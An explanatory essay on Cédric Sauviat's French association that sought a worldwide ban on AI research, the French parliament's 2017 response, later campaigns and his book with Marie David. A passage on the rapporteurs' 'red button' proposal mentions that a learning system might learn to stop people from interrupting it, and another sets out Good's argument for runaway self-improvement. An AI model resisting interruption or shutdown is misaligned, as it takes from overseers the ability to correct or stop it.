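# Cédric Sauviat and the French campaign to ban artificial intelligence research

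## Who is Cédric Sauviat, and what did his association demand?

Cédric Sauviat is a French engineer and company head. In July 2015 he founded the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA, the "French association against artificial intelligence"). AFCIA wanted a worldwide legal ban on artificial intelligence (AI) research and set out to lobby the French authorities for one. In 2019 Sauviat and Marie David, also an engineer, published a book against AI.

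Little about Sauviat's career is public. The publisher's note to Sauviat and David's *La nouvelle barbarie* describes him as a graduate of the École polytechnique and the head of a company. According to the note, he had campaigned for several years for a debate on the consequences of AI and spoke regularly in the media on the subject. The note gives no company name, newspaper, broadcaster or date, so it doesn't help trace what he argued in the press between 2015 and 2018.

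The École polytechnique is one of the *grandes écoles*, the selective schools outside the ordinary university system that supply much of France's engineering, administrative and business elite. OPECST (2017), the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, considers it one of the schools to which French AI research owes its international reputation. Sauviat therefore came from the same milieu as many of the people whose work he wanted to stop. His background is some reason not to dismiss his concerns as uninformed, though a Polytechnique degree doesn't prove expertise in AI, and the publisher credits only David with having run AI teams.

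The main source on AFCIA is the report on AI that OPECST adopted in March 2017. Its rapporteurs, the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, met Sauviat and disagreed with him, but they quoted his association directly. Those quotations are the strongest evidence of what it demanded.

### The debate in 2015

AI was then, as now, a loose name for many techniques. The rapporteurs counted about fifty subfields, from machine translation to robotics, all of which rely on algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that a computer carries out. Much of the excitement at the time came from deep learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A medical image classifier is a typical product. Its developers collect thousands of scans that doctors have marked as healthy or diseased. The program guesses the label for each scan,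 compares its guess with the doctor's label, and adjusts its internal numbers to make its next guess slightly more accurate. After enough rounds, it can sort new scans, but it can't do anything else.

A program of this kind can beat a person at its one job. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though it could not have answered a quiz question. Another IBM system, Watson, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In this debate, superhuman AI usually means a system that exceeds human intelligence in general, across science, planning, persuasion and whatever else people use their minds for. No such system existed in 2015. AFCIA called such AI *suprahumaine*, and other writers call it superintelligence.

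In a BBC interview that OPECST quotes, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that existing forms of AI had proved very useful, but that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He said humans could not compete with it because they are limited by slow biological evolution. Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, expected machine intelligence to become strong enough to cause problems within a few decades.

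In the rapporteurs' account, AI suddenly entered French public debate in January 2015 with an open letter initiated by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on risks to humanity from new technologies. Seven hundred people signed at first, most of them scientists and business leaders, and more than 5,000 others had signed within a year. The rapporteurs describe the letter as a warning about the potential dangers of AI and complain that no serious argument supported it. Although they are hostile to the letter, they report that it aimed for ethical rules and a code of conduct for public and private research, which presupposes that the research would continue.

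In the second letter, from July 2015, more than a thousand signatories did call for a ban, but only on "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The letter followed two meetings of experts in Geneva on such weapons, and its organisers released it at the opening of an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. According to the rapporteurs, the signatories argued that AI might eventually prove more dangerous than nuclear warheads. AI researchers could sign the letter and continue their work, provided their laboratories did not make weapons.

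The rapporteurs list AFCIA and the two letters together as symptoms of the same mood. The July letter cannot have prompted Sauviat to found the association, because AFCIA filed its statutes on 18 July 2015, a week before the Buenos Aires conference opened. The January letter may have influenced him, as may Facebook's choice in June 2015 of Paris over London for a new AI research laboratory, but whether either did is unknown.

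### The association

A French association needs only two people and a declaration to the authorities to acquire legal standing, so the filing establishes a date but does not show how large the association was. AFCIA's name differs by one word from that of the existing Association française *pour* l'intelligence artificielle (AFIA), which brought together about 300 people from the field. AFCIA defined itself as a lobbying association, and its stated purpose was to obtain the ban from the public authorities, so its success or failure is easy to define.

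The association's day-to-day activities are harder to establish. OPECST lists AFCIA among bodies that had produced reports on AI, alongside the European Parliament, the White House and AFIA, but gives no title for AFCIA's report. The background of the association's website showed images from *Metropolis* and *The Matrix*, two films in which machines deceive or enslave people. The rapporteurs found the site "édifiante" ("edifying"), a word that can be ironic in French as in English. The images did not help Sauviat's credibility with readers who already suspected that fear of AI came from the cinema, though they have no bearing on whether his argument was sound.

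The rapporteurs also wrote that France was apparently the only country with such an association. They used the French conditional, which marks a claim as unconfirmed, and the claim needs that caution. France had other groups hostile to modern technology, among them the collective Pièces et main-d'œuvre, which the rapporteurs mention in a footnote. Abroad, research centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley studied the dangers of advanced AI or looked for ways to make it safe. But a group whose whole purpose was to outlaw AI research does seem to have been unusual in 2015.

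AFCIA had at least a potential audience. In a 2016 survey by the French polling firm IFOP, 67% of respondents saw AI as valuable for individual and collective well-being, and 65% were worried about the growing autonomy of machines, so many must have held both views. AFCIA's membership numbers and its officers other than Sauviat are unknown, and it is unclear whether the association still exists.

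### The demand

In one statement, AFCIA judges "illegitimate and dangerous" any scientific research that aims to create "organismes à intelligence artificielle suprahumaine" (organisms or entities with superhuman artificial intelligence). In another, it seeks "l'interdiction légale de la recherche en intelligence artificielle à l'échelle mondiale" (a worldwide legal ban on AI research) to avoid "un avenir funeste pour l'humanité" (a dire future for humanity). OPECST introduces the second quotation by reporting that AFCIA considered the ban the *only* way to avoid that future. The argument depends heavily on the word "only", which is outside the quotation marks and so may be a paraphrase.

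Set out in steps, with the missing parts filled in, the argument runs:

1. Some scientists are trying to create superhuman AI.
2. Their research is illegitimate and dangerous, and if it continues humanity faces a dire future.
3. Only a worldwide legal ban on AI research can prevent that future.
4. Preventing it matters more than anything the research would otherwise have brought.
5. Therefore AI research should be illegal everywhere.

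The first three steps stay close to AFCIA's words as the rapporteurs report them. Step 4 is an addition, but the conclusion does not follow without something like it, because a person could accept that AI research is dangerous and still think the medicines or the wealth are worth the risk.

Step 2 contains two separate charges. "Dangerous" is a prediction, which evidence could in principle refute, for example if engineers found a reliable way to control a superhuman system. "Illegitimate" is a moral or political judgment. Someone might believe that no scientist has the right to create humanity's superior, or that no laboratory may make that decision for everyone. Proof of safety would not answer the first objection and might not answer the second. AFCIA used both words but gave no reasons for either in the two statements. It also did not explain there how the dire future would come about,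 whereas Hawking named a mechanism, competition with something that improves faster than people do.

The larger problem is the move from step 2 to step 3. AFCIA condemns research that aims at superhuman AI, but it asks for a ban on all AI research, which is a much broader field.

### Two readings of the ban

On the narrow reading, "AI research" in the second statement means only the research condemned in the first. A team building a medical image classifier could then continue its work, because even a program that finds tumours better than any radiologist can do nothing else. The law would apply to laboratories trying to build a general intelligence greater than ours. This assumes that *suprahumaine* meant superhuman in general. If it covered superiority at a single task, the ban would include the classifier and chess programs even on the narrow reading.

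On the broad reading, the words mean what they appear to mean, and the classifier team would have to stop, along with nearly everyone else in the field. OPECST reproduces an inventory of the main laboratories working on AI at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. According to its somewhat dated figures, they had close to 300 researchers. Some worked on machine translation or aids for disabled people, and a dozen belonged to a medical engineering laboratory in Grenoble, which is very close to the classifier example. The rapporteurs also counted 240 French start-ups specialising in AI, whose development work would be at risk as well.

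Even on the broad reading, the ban on research that AFCIA asked for would not cover using a finished product. A hospital that had already bought a classifier could presumably go on reading scans with it. It is less clear whether its engineers could retrain the program when the hospital replaced its scanner, because retraining is both routine maintenance and the basic experimental procedure of the field. A statute would have to distinguish maintenance from research.

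The narrow version has its own drafting problem. It bans research according to its purpose, since AFCIA's phrase is "visant à créer" (aiming to create). Suppose two laboratories develop the same improved method of learning from images, one to detect cancer and the other as a step towards general intelligence. Only the second would break the law, even though their code is identical, and it could avoid the ban by describing its purpose more modestly. Once the cancer team published its method, anyone trying to build general intelligence could also use it.

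That last point suggests how the two statements could fit together. If ordinary AI research steadily supplies the parts for superhuman AI, or if no inspector can tell the two kinds of work apart, then stopping the dangerous work requires stopping all of it. This position is coherent but demands far more than the narrow reading, because it gives up the tumour detector for the sake of safety. It also needs a premise that neither statement contains. Otherwise, the broad reading rests on the plain wording of the demand and on the association's name, which opposes artificial intelligence without qualification. The only support for the narrow reading is the reason AFCIA gave, a dire future for humanity, which nobody expects from a program that sorts scans. The wording is the better guide to what a lobbying group wanted legislators to enact, so the broad reading is somewhat more likely, though not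 certain.

The publisher's 2019 note describes Sauviat as campaigning for "l'émergence d'un débat" (the emergence of a debate) and does not mention the ban. This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because a publisher selling a book to general readers has a motive to choose the milder phrase.

There is less doubt about how long AFCIA wanted the prohibition to last. It demanded an *interdiction*, or ban, with no end date and no test that researchers could pass in order to resume. A moratorium, by contrast, suspends an activity for a time or until certain conditions are met. Jacques Attali, an economist and former presidential adviser, called for a moratorium on AI technologies at the end of 2016.

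AFCIA did not explain in its two statements why the ban should apply "on a world scale", but the reason is evident. If only one country banned the research, its laboratories could move to another, and the danger to humanity would be the same wherever the machine was built. Yet the association took its case only to the French authorities. Parliament could outlaw AI research in France, but to stop it elsewhere, France could at most propose a treaty and try to persuade other governments to sign it.

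## How did the French state answer, and does the case for a ban hold up?

Sauviat put his case to the French parliament's science office on 24 November 2016, sixteen months after he founded AFCIA. Marie David came with him. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (De Ganay and Gillot, 2017) lists her as an "éditrice" (publisher or editor) and a member of the association's *bureau*, its executive committee. On the same day the rapporteurs heard Max Dauchet, who chaired a commission on the ethics of computing research, and Flora Fischer, who led a working group on AI for a network of large companies.

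In half a sentence, the rapporteurs judged Sauviat's discourse well constructed but his analyses "excessives voire infondées" (excessive or even unfounded), without naming the analyses they meant. They also took AFCIA as a sign of a climate of anxiety, because France seemed to be the only country with such an association. A single association is weak evidence of a nation's mood. The survey figures they give are much better evidence, since 65% of French respondents were worried, compared with 36% of British and 22% of American respondents.

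Under a heading about "catastrophist" images of AI and the pressure they put on research, De Ganay and Gillot listed AFCIA among recent events that might seem to highlight the risks of AI. The list also includes a fatal crash in a self-driving Tesla and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into racism within hours. The rapporteurs thus treated the campaign as a problem of public acceptance more than an argument to answer, and they did not go through AFCIA's claims one by one. At the meeting that adopted the report, Gillot blamed the public's unease largely on false visions of catastrophe "propagées par des ignorants" (spread by ignorant people). She named nobody, but the phrase is hard to reconcile with the well-constructed discourse of the two engineers she had met.

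### The rapporteurs' case

Their real answer to AFCIA is in their general comments on superhuman AI. They wrote that it makes no sense to deny the possibility, and they accepted that it might pose a risk in the long term. They even quoted an explanation of how machines could surpass people, which AFCIA's two statements lack. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

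What they rejected was the timetable. De Ganay told his colleagues on 14 March 2017 that superintelligence was not among the short- and medium-term risks, that the long-term threat was uncertain, and that its imminence was "pur fantasme" (pure fantasy). De Ganay and Gillot gave several reasons:

- Nobody can demonstrate scientifically when such a machine will arrive.
- Human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation, because it also involves emotions and the body.
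- The most impressive systems were narrow. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not speak or tell a cat from a dog.
- People and machines do best together. In chess, the rapporteurs wrote, a human working with a program could still beat any program alone.

The first reason is too weak to justify the phrase "pure fantasy", because if nobody can say when superhuman AI will come, nobody can rule out that it will come soon. The second reason doesn't settle whether AI could be dangerous. The rapporteurs drew on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man locked in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Searle's example may show that a machine can't understand anything, but it doesn't show that the machine's answers would be bad. A system that plans better than people do could be dangerous whether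 or not it understands its plans. The argument from narrow systems was the best of the four in 2017, though it described the technology of the time and could go out of date.

The choice of witnesses is also a little odd. Several of the people the rapporteurs quoted to calm fears worked for companies building AI, among them Yann LeCun of Facebook, Rob High of IBM and Greg Corrado of Google. Yet the rapporteurs wondered whether large technology firms and Elon Musk were funding work on the danger of human extinction to distract from privacy and the use of personal data. They gave the firms the benefit of the doubt, but a commercial motive can lead firms to reassure the public at least as easily as to alarm it. The rapporteurs also had support from academic witnesses, such as the roboticist Raja Chatila. They recorded one dissent, from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute,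 who thought strong AI might arrive sooner than expected.

The rapporteurs' legal position was nearly the opposite of AFCIA's. In Proposal 1 of the report's fifteen, they warned against "une contrainte juridique trop forte" (too strong a legal constraint) on AI research. They refused to limit research in advance under the precautionary principle, which allows the authorities to act against a serious risk before science has confirmed it. They argued that such limits would go against the scientific spirit and leave France unable to compete with the United States, China and Japan.

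The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, preferred to keep the machines under control. In Proposal 2, they called for emergency stops, or "red buttons", on AI systems and robots. They knew that Google had already raised the possibility that a learning system might learn to stop people from interrupting it, and that cutting off a system that runs something like a city's electricity could itself cause serious harm. Chatila told them that by the time anyone presses the button, it is already too late. So they took loss of control seriously as an engineering problem, but dismissed the version of it that worried Sauviat.

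OPECST's president, the deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut, made the suggestion closest to AFCIA's. At the adoption meeting he complained that the proposals were too national. He pointed to the Oviedo convention, a European treaty on biology and medicine, whose Article 13 forbids changes to the human genome that descendants would inherit. He asked whether it was time to extend this type of agreement, perhaps with UNESCO as supervisor. He was not replying to AFCIA and did not propose outlawing AI research, but AFCIA's demand would have needed a treaty of this kind, one that prohibits a whole line of work because of what it might do to the species. The rapporteurs answered him by discussing the shortcomings of the European Commission, and the office adopted the report unanimously.

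### The Villani report and "AI for Humanity"

The government then set out to expand AI research. In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Cédric Villani, a deputy and Fields Medal-winning mathematician, six months to prepare a strategy. Villani's small team included a research director from Inria (the national institute for computing research), staff of the government's advisory council on digital affairs, and an armaments engineer (Villani 2018).

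The strategy starts from data because most AI applications depend on having enough of it. Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018) argues that France and Europe must invent their own model to find a place beside the United States and China, and that they need not build a "European Google" to do so. President Emmanuel Macron presented the resulting plan in March 2018 under the English name "AI for Humanity" and promised about €1.5 billion of public money by 2022, or at least €300 million a year. A year earlier, an Inria director had told the OPECST rapporteurs that France needed about €100 million a year, including private money.

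Villani also made proposals on ethics. He wanted experts to be able to audit algorithms, engineers to study ethics as part of their training, and a national committee to give public advice on digital technology and AI. All of these proposals assume that AI research will continue. In April 2018 he presented the report to OPECST, at a meeting recorded in its *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018). OPECST had heard Sauviat seventeen months earlier, and Villani, who had written the national AI strategy, was now its first vice-president.

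It is unknown whether Sauviat ever commented on Villani's report or the strategy, but their positions conflict. Villani wanted a European way of developing AI, with safeguards. According to the publisher's summary of Sauviat and David's book, AI is unlike other technologies because it contains a disturbing view of human beings. If that is right, a French system contains the same view as a Californian one, and an auditor checking the algorithm for bias or error would not find it. Changing the supplier or adding safeguards would then not settle the dispute, because it is about whether to have the technology at all.

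### Weighing a ban

A ban on dangerous research makes sense if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the research continues, *q* the chance that remains under a ban, *L* the size of the loss, and *B* the benefits that the ban gives up. The ban is worth having if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*.

Critics usually dispute different parts of this comparison. Those who call the danger speculative think *p* is tiny. Those who think nobody could enforce a worldwide ban expect *q* to be about as large as *p*, so the ban would achieve nothing. Others argue that *B* is large. AFCIA's separate charge that the research is "illegitimate" doesn't depend on this calculation, because it would stand even if *p* were zero.

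**The danger is speculative.** AFCIA's best reply is that *p* need not be large. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, not counting people not yet born. But the same arithmetic would justify banning almost anything that someone can connect to extinction, however fancifully. So *p* needs support beyond the bare possibility, and AFCIA offered none in its two 2017 statements.

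A single general-purpose model can now hold a conversation, recognise cats and write software, so the argument from AlphaGo's narrowness no longer works. In chess, a human partner now adds little to the best programs. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Good's argument also depends on AI being able to do AI research.

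Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey on when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, answered 2047. Beating 90th-percentile professionals is easier than beating the top experts, so the gap between these forecasts and the shorter ones is even larger than the dates suggest.

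The rapporteurs were wrong about the medium term if the AI Futures Project is right that superhuman AI could arrive within about eleven years of the OPECST report, but their timetable was sound if the panel is right. Either way, "pure fantasy" now looks like the wrong description, because informed forecasters give the event something like even odds within fourteen months, even if they turn out to be wrong. Some of the prophets the rapporteurs criticised also made poor predictions. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but they did not have them by 2023. AFCIA set no date in its two statements, so it has neither missed a deadline nor made a successful forecast.

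The tone in Paris has only partly shifted. OPECST still writes of irrational anxieties in the summary of its late-2024 report on AI, but it also examines about ten projects for global AI governance, the level at which Le Déaut had wanted to work. Stéphane Piednoir, the office's president, opened a hearing recorded in OPECST's *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA ? »* (2026) by saying that the advances sometimes make one dizzy. Villani went a little further on the television channel Public Sénat on 1 November 2026, when he said that mathematicians had been "naïfs" (naive). He was conceding a misjudgment by his own profession, but not that the research should have been illegal.

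The objection that **nobody could enforce a ban** is decisive against one in France alone. De Ganay and Gillot report that France had about 5,300 AI researchers in 230 public teams, by the government's provisional count. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat told the rapporteurs that almost all the students from the specialised master's courses at the École normale supérieure in Paris already left the country as soon as they graduated. A national ban would have led many of the others to leave too. AFCIA asked for a worldwide ban, and the rapporteurs wanted any legal constraint on research to be European or international, so the two sides agreed on this one point.

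The Oviedo convention is a fair comparison for judging whether a worldwide ban on AI research could work. It binds only the states that ratify it, and neither Britain nor Germany has signed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice has remained very rare. A prohibition can therefore hold fairly well without every country joining, if most governments want it to. But governments gain little from edited babies, while they expect wealth and military power from AI.

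Supporters of a ban have a better argument based on hardware. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could look for those instead of guessing at researchers' aims, which would also avoid the drafting problem of the narrow ban. Any limit on computing power would have to fall over time, because better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips. A ban would still need the consent of the United States and China. No comparable check would work for the broad reading of AFCIA's demand, because a student can do AI research on a laptop.

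**A ban would give up real benefits.** The OPECST rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, expected AI to help in health care, disability, disaster management and road safety. On road safety, they observed that the first death in a Tesla on autopilot came after 209 million kilometres, whereas American vehicles in general have one death every 152 million. This comparison does not show whether the Tesla was safer than average. A car exactly as dangerous as the average would have about a one-in-four chance of covering 209 million kilometres before its first death, and drivers tend to use autopilot on motorways, where fatal crashes are rarer anyway.

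Still, some of the benefits are real, and a ban on all AI research would forfeit future ones. The best reply is to ban only attempts to build superhuman AI, which would leave the medical image classifier alone and reduce *B* to whatever superhuman AI itself might have brought. That reply was stronger in 2017, when a program that read scans had little in common with anything that might become a general intelligence. Now developers often build specialised tools on top of general-purpose models, so limiting the models would hold back some of the tools as well. Because the ban has no end date, the lost benefits would grow every year.

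### Later campaigns

More recent campaigners have mostly asked for something narrower than AFCIA did. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. This matches the narrow reading of AFCIA's demand, except that the ban would end once those conditions were met, which makes it a moratorium despite the word "prohibition". The requirement for public support also partly addresses the charge of illegitimacy.

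The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and other organisations launched a coalition called Hiatus in February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. Hiatus opposes the mass deployment of AI because of the harm it already does to rights, work and the environment. Its target is almost the opposite of AFCIA's, since under a ban on research a welfare office could keep using an algorithm it had already bought, which is the sort of use Hiatus fights. Its members can also make their case without forecasting superhuman machines, so their argument doesn't depend on the dispute over dates.

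The closest parallel to AFCIA's attempt to stop AI research by law is now in an American court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's unfair business practices law, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. In 2017, the French rapporteurs had quoted people from Google and Facebook to show that such fears were exaggerated.

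There is no evidence that Sauviat influenced any of these campaigns. But like him, the American plaintiffs could win at home without stopping research abroad. Even a complete victory would bind only five companies, and laboratories in China could carry on.

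## What does the book mean by a "new barbarism"?

In 2019 Éditions du Rocher published *Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie* by Sauviat and Marie David. David had led several teams working on AI and "big data" (the analysis of very large collections of records) in banking and insurance. The publisher doesn't name her employers or give dates. Firms in those industries commonly use such systems to decide who gets a loan, spot fraudulent claims or set premiums, so she had probably seen firsthand what happens when software is used to make decisions about people. Her experience gives some weight to the book's claims about institutions, but it gives her no special authority on the philosophy that much of the argument depends on.

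The main public source for that argument is the publisher's summary, a sales text of about two hundred words. So some of the bluntness may be the publisher's, and the authors may well take a whole chapter to defend a claim that gets half a line in the summary.

### The argument

The summary starts with small conveniences: geolocation, automatic replies to e-mails, shopping suggestions that match the customer's tastes. The GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, the usual French shorthand for the large American technology firms) assure everyone that this is "pour notre bien" (for our own good). Sauviat and David disagree, roughly as follows:

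1. AI is not a technology like the others, because it contains a philosophy, a disturbing view of life and of human beings.
2. This view makes human and machine equivalent. It lets people imagine "une pensée sans sujet" (thought without a subject), which denies subjectivity.
3. AI imitates people and sometimes surpasses them in areas essential to social life, such as justice, medicine and the organisation of work.
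4. People therefore risk becoming passive, while human relations break down and democracy loses its foundations.
5. In return they get services that are efficient and sometimes useful, but that mostly enrich the GAFA.
6. None of this is an irrevocable course of history.

The claim that AI "contains" a view of human beings is doubtful if taken literally, and no experiment could prove it. A program that forecasts storms simulates them, but its programmers don't have to believe that storms consist of arithmetic. An engineer can likewise build software that finds tumours without holding any opinion about the minds of radiologists.

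The claim is more plausible when it concerns the people who use the software. A hospital that replaces a second radiologist with a program for reading scans is treating the two as interchangeable, at least for that purpose. Cranes also replace labourers, and nobody finds this insulting to humanity, but few people think that lifting heavy things makes them human. Judging and diagnosing come closer, which may be why the book treats AI differently from other machines.

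In the phrase "thought without a subject", the subject is the person who has the thought. When a doctor suspects cancer, there is a person who suspects it, who may be worried about it, and whom the patient can question. A program can print the same suspicion although, most people suppose, nobody is there to have it. It doesn't follow that subjectivity is unreal or unimportant, since human thoughts would still have thinkers even if some machine thoughts had none. The authors need a further premise, perhaps that an institution that can get its answers without a person will stop caring whether a person is involved. Evidence about how institutions behave could count for or against that premise.

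The absence of a human also matters more in some fields than in others. A defendant may want a human judge even if a program would make fewer mistakes, because the judge has to listen to him and answer for the sentence. A patient with a tumour mostly wants it found, and may care less whether a person or a program finds it.

The argument is weakest where it connects the philosophy to the social damage, which the publisher does with the single word "ainsi" (thus). A radiologist who works with a reliable alarm might grow careless whatever anyone believes about subjectivity, just as a driver who relies on satellite navigation may stop learning the roads. The damage would then be real, but ordinary technologies do the same kind of damage, so AI would be less exceptional than the authors maintain.

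Evidence can help to answer whether machines surpass people, whether people become passive and who makes the money. The harm to democracy is harder to test because the publisher gives no mechanism for it. Medicine is the most useful of the authors' three fields here because researchers have run proper trials.

### Does medical AI make doctors passive?

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or screening with AI software. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also gave the radiologists advice. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Most of the results come from the trial's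 final analysis, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists in the AI group found about one more cancer for every 700 women without raising more false alarms, and they did 44% less reading, so "sometimes useful" understates how much the AI helped.

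The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, and that small difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra tumours might therefore have been found at the next screening anyway, or might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

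It also can't show whether the radiologists became passive, because the researchers measured radiologists and software working together. To find out, someone would have to take the software away after a few years and test the radiologists alone.

Researchers have done something close to this with colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, mainly by helping doctors find small ones.

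In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, researchers in Poland compared examinations done without the software before and after the endoscopists began to use AI routinely. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is how the passivity predicted in the book would look in a clinic, with doctors who have come to wait for the software to point out adenomas. But the study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall. Sánchez classes evidence of this kind as a signal that needs further testing.

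A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% and then fell to 36.3%, but the gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination.

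The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. With so few doctors, the data on the experienced group are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish six. These doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, and the researchers had expected the benefit to last, but it apparently didn't. On this evidence, the software neither improved nor harmed their skills in a lasting way, although three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

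Besides losing skills, people can become passive by following the machine when it is wrong. In experiments that Sánchez reviews, doctors reading scans were much less accurate when the software made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Bad advice from a model misled even physicians with AI training. These studies were small or had other weaknesses, but they support Sauviat and David better than the colonoscopy results do.

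Doctors also ignore good advice. In a randomised trial with written cases, physicians who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored 76%, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The model did outperform the doctors, as the authors acknowledge it sometimes does, but passive doctors would have copied its answers and scored far higher. Perhaps the doctors didn't know how to question it, or trusted themselves too much. Either way, their problem was nearly the opposite of the one the authors predict.

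The medical examples also fit badly with the claim about profits. A specialist company, ScreenPoint Medical, makes the mammography software. Cosmo Intelligent Medical Devices of Dublin developed the colonoscopy system that the Norwegian doctors used, and the medical equipment firm Medtronic distributes it. None of these companies is part of the GAFA. The claim may be much more accurate for targeted shopping, which the publisher also mentions.

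Mammography is an easy case for AI in one respect, because women in a screening programme seldom meet the radiologist who reads their scans, so AI has little human relationship to destroy. Telling patients their diagnosis or deciding whether a prisoner should get parole would be harder cases, and the Swedish results don't show that using AI for them would be harmless.

### Why "barbarism"?

It is not clear why Sauviat and David chose the word "barbarism", since the publisher uses it only in the title. In French, *barbarie* can mean either cruelty or a lack of civilisation. Nothing in the summary concerns cruelty, so they probably mean the loss of civilisation. That would also explain "new", because people usually associate barbarism with a lack of advanced techniques, whereas this kind would come from the most advanced ones.

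Schismenos's *Artificial Intelligence and Barbarism* similarly warns of a "digital barbarism" in which control by algorithms slowly erodes autonomy and critical thought. He sees the barbarism in these effects on people, whereas for Sauviat and David it may begin earlier, as soon as a society accepts that a person and a machine are equivalent, even if the machine works perfectly and nobody has lost any skill. If so, the medical trials could show that Sauviat and David are wrong about the consequences without answering their main objection. There is no sign that either book influenced the other.

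The word "barbarism" can put readers off. Someone who is grateful that a program found her tumour is unlikely to see barbarism in it, and may stop reading before she reaches the more careful arguments.

### Silicon Valley and the transhumanists

The book disputes Silicon Valley's assurances that its products are for everyone's good and that nobody could stop them anyway. If AI really were unstoppable, there would be little point in claiming that it was good, because people would have to accept it either way. Claiming that AI is inevitable therefore lets the firms avoid arguing over whether it is good, an argument they might lose.

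A French example of the second idea comes from Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and essayist. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he predicts that AI will exceed the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027 and argues that adapting to it can't be delayed any longer. He wants to retrain the young and replace senior officials who don't understand AI. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to give AI political power, and he would not let it improve itself without supervision. But he treats its arrival as settled, which Sauviat and David dispute.

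History gives their view some support. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, which shows that a rich country can give up a technology that works. Alexandre could answer that other countries kept nuclear power, and that a country which expects its neighbours to develop AI should prepare for it whether or not it approves.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. The publisher does not mention it, so it is unclear how far the book attacks it by name, but anyone who rejects the equivalence of human and machine will disagree with at least some transhumanists. Not all French transhumanists admire Silicon Valley. Marc Roux is president of the Association française transhumaniste – Technoprog, and *Marc Roux*, a speaker's profile from IRCAM, describes the association as progressive. In 2016 he published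 a book on transhumanism in the service of social progress. Such a transhumanist could agree that the GAFA take too large a share of the gains, and conclude that governments should distribute the technology more fairly. Fairer distribution would answer the complaint about money, but not the one about what AI does to people's idea of themselves.

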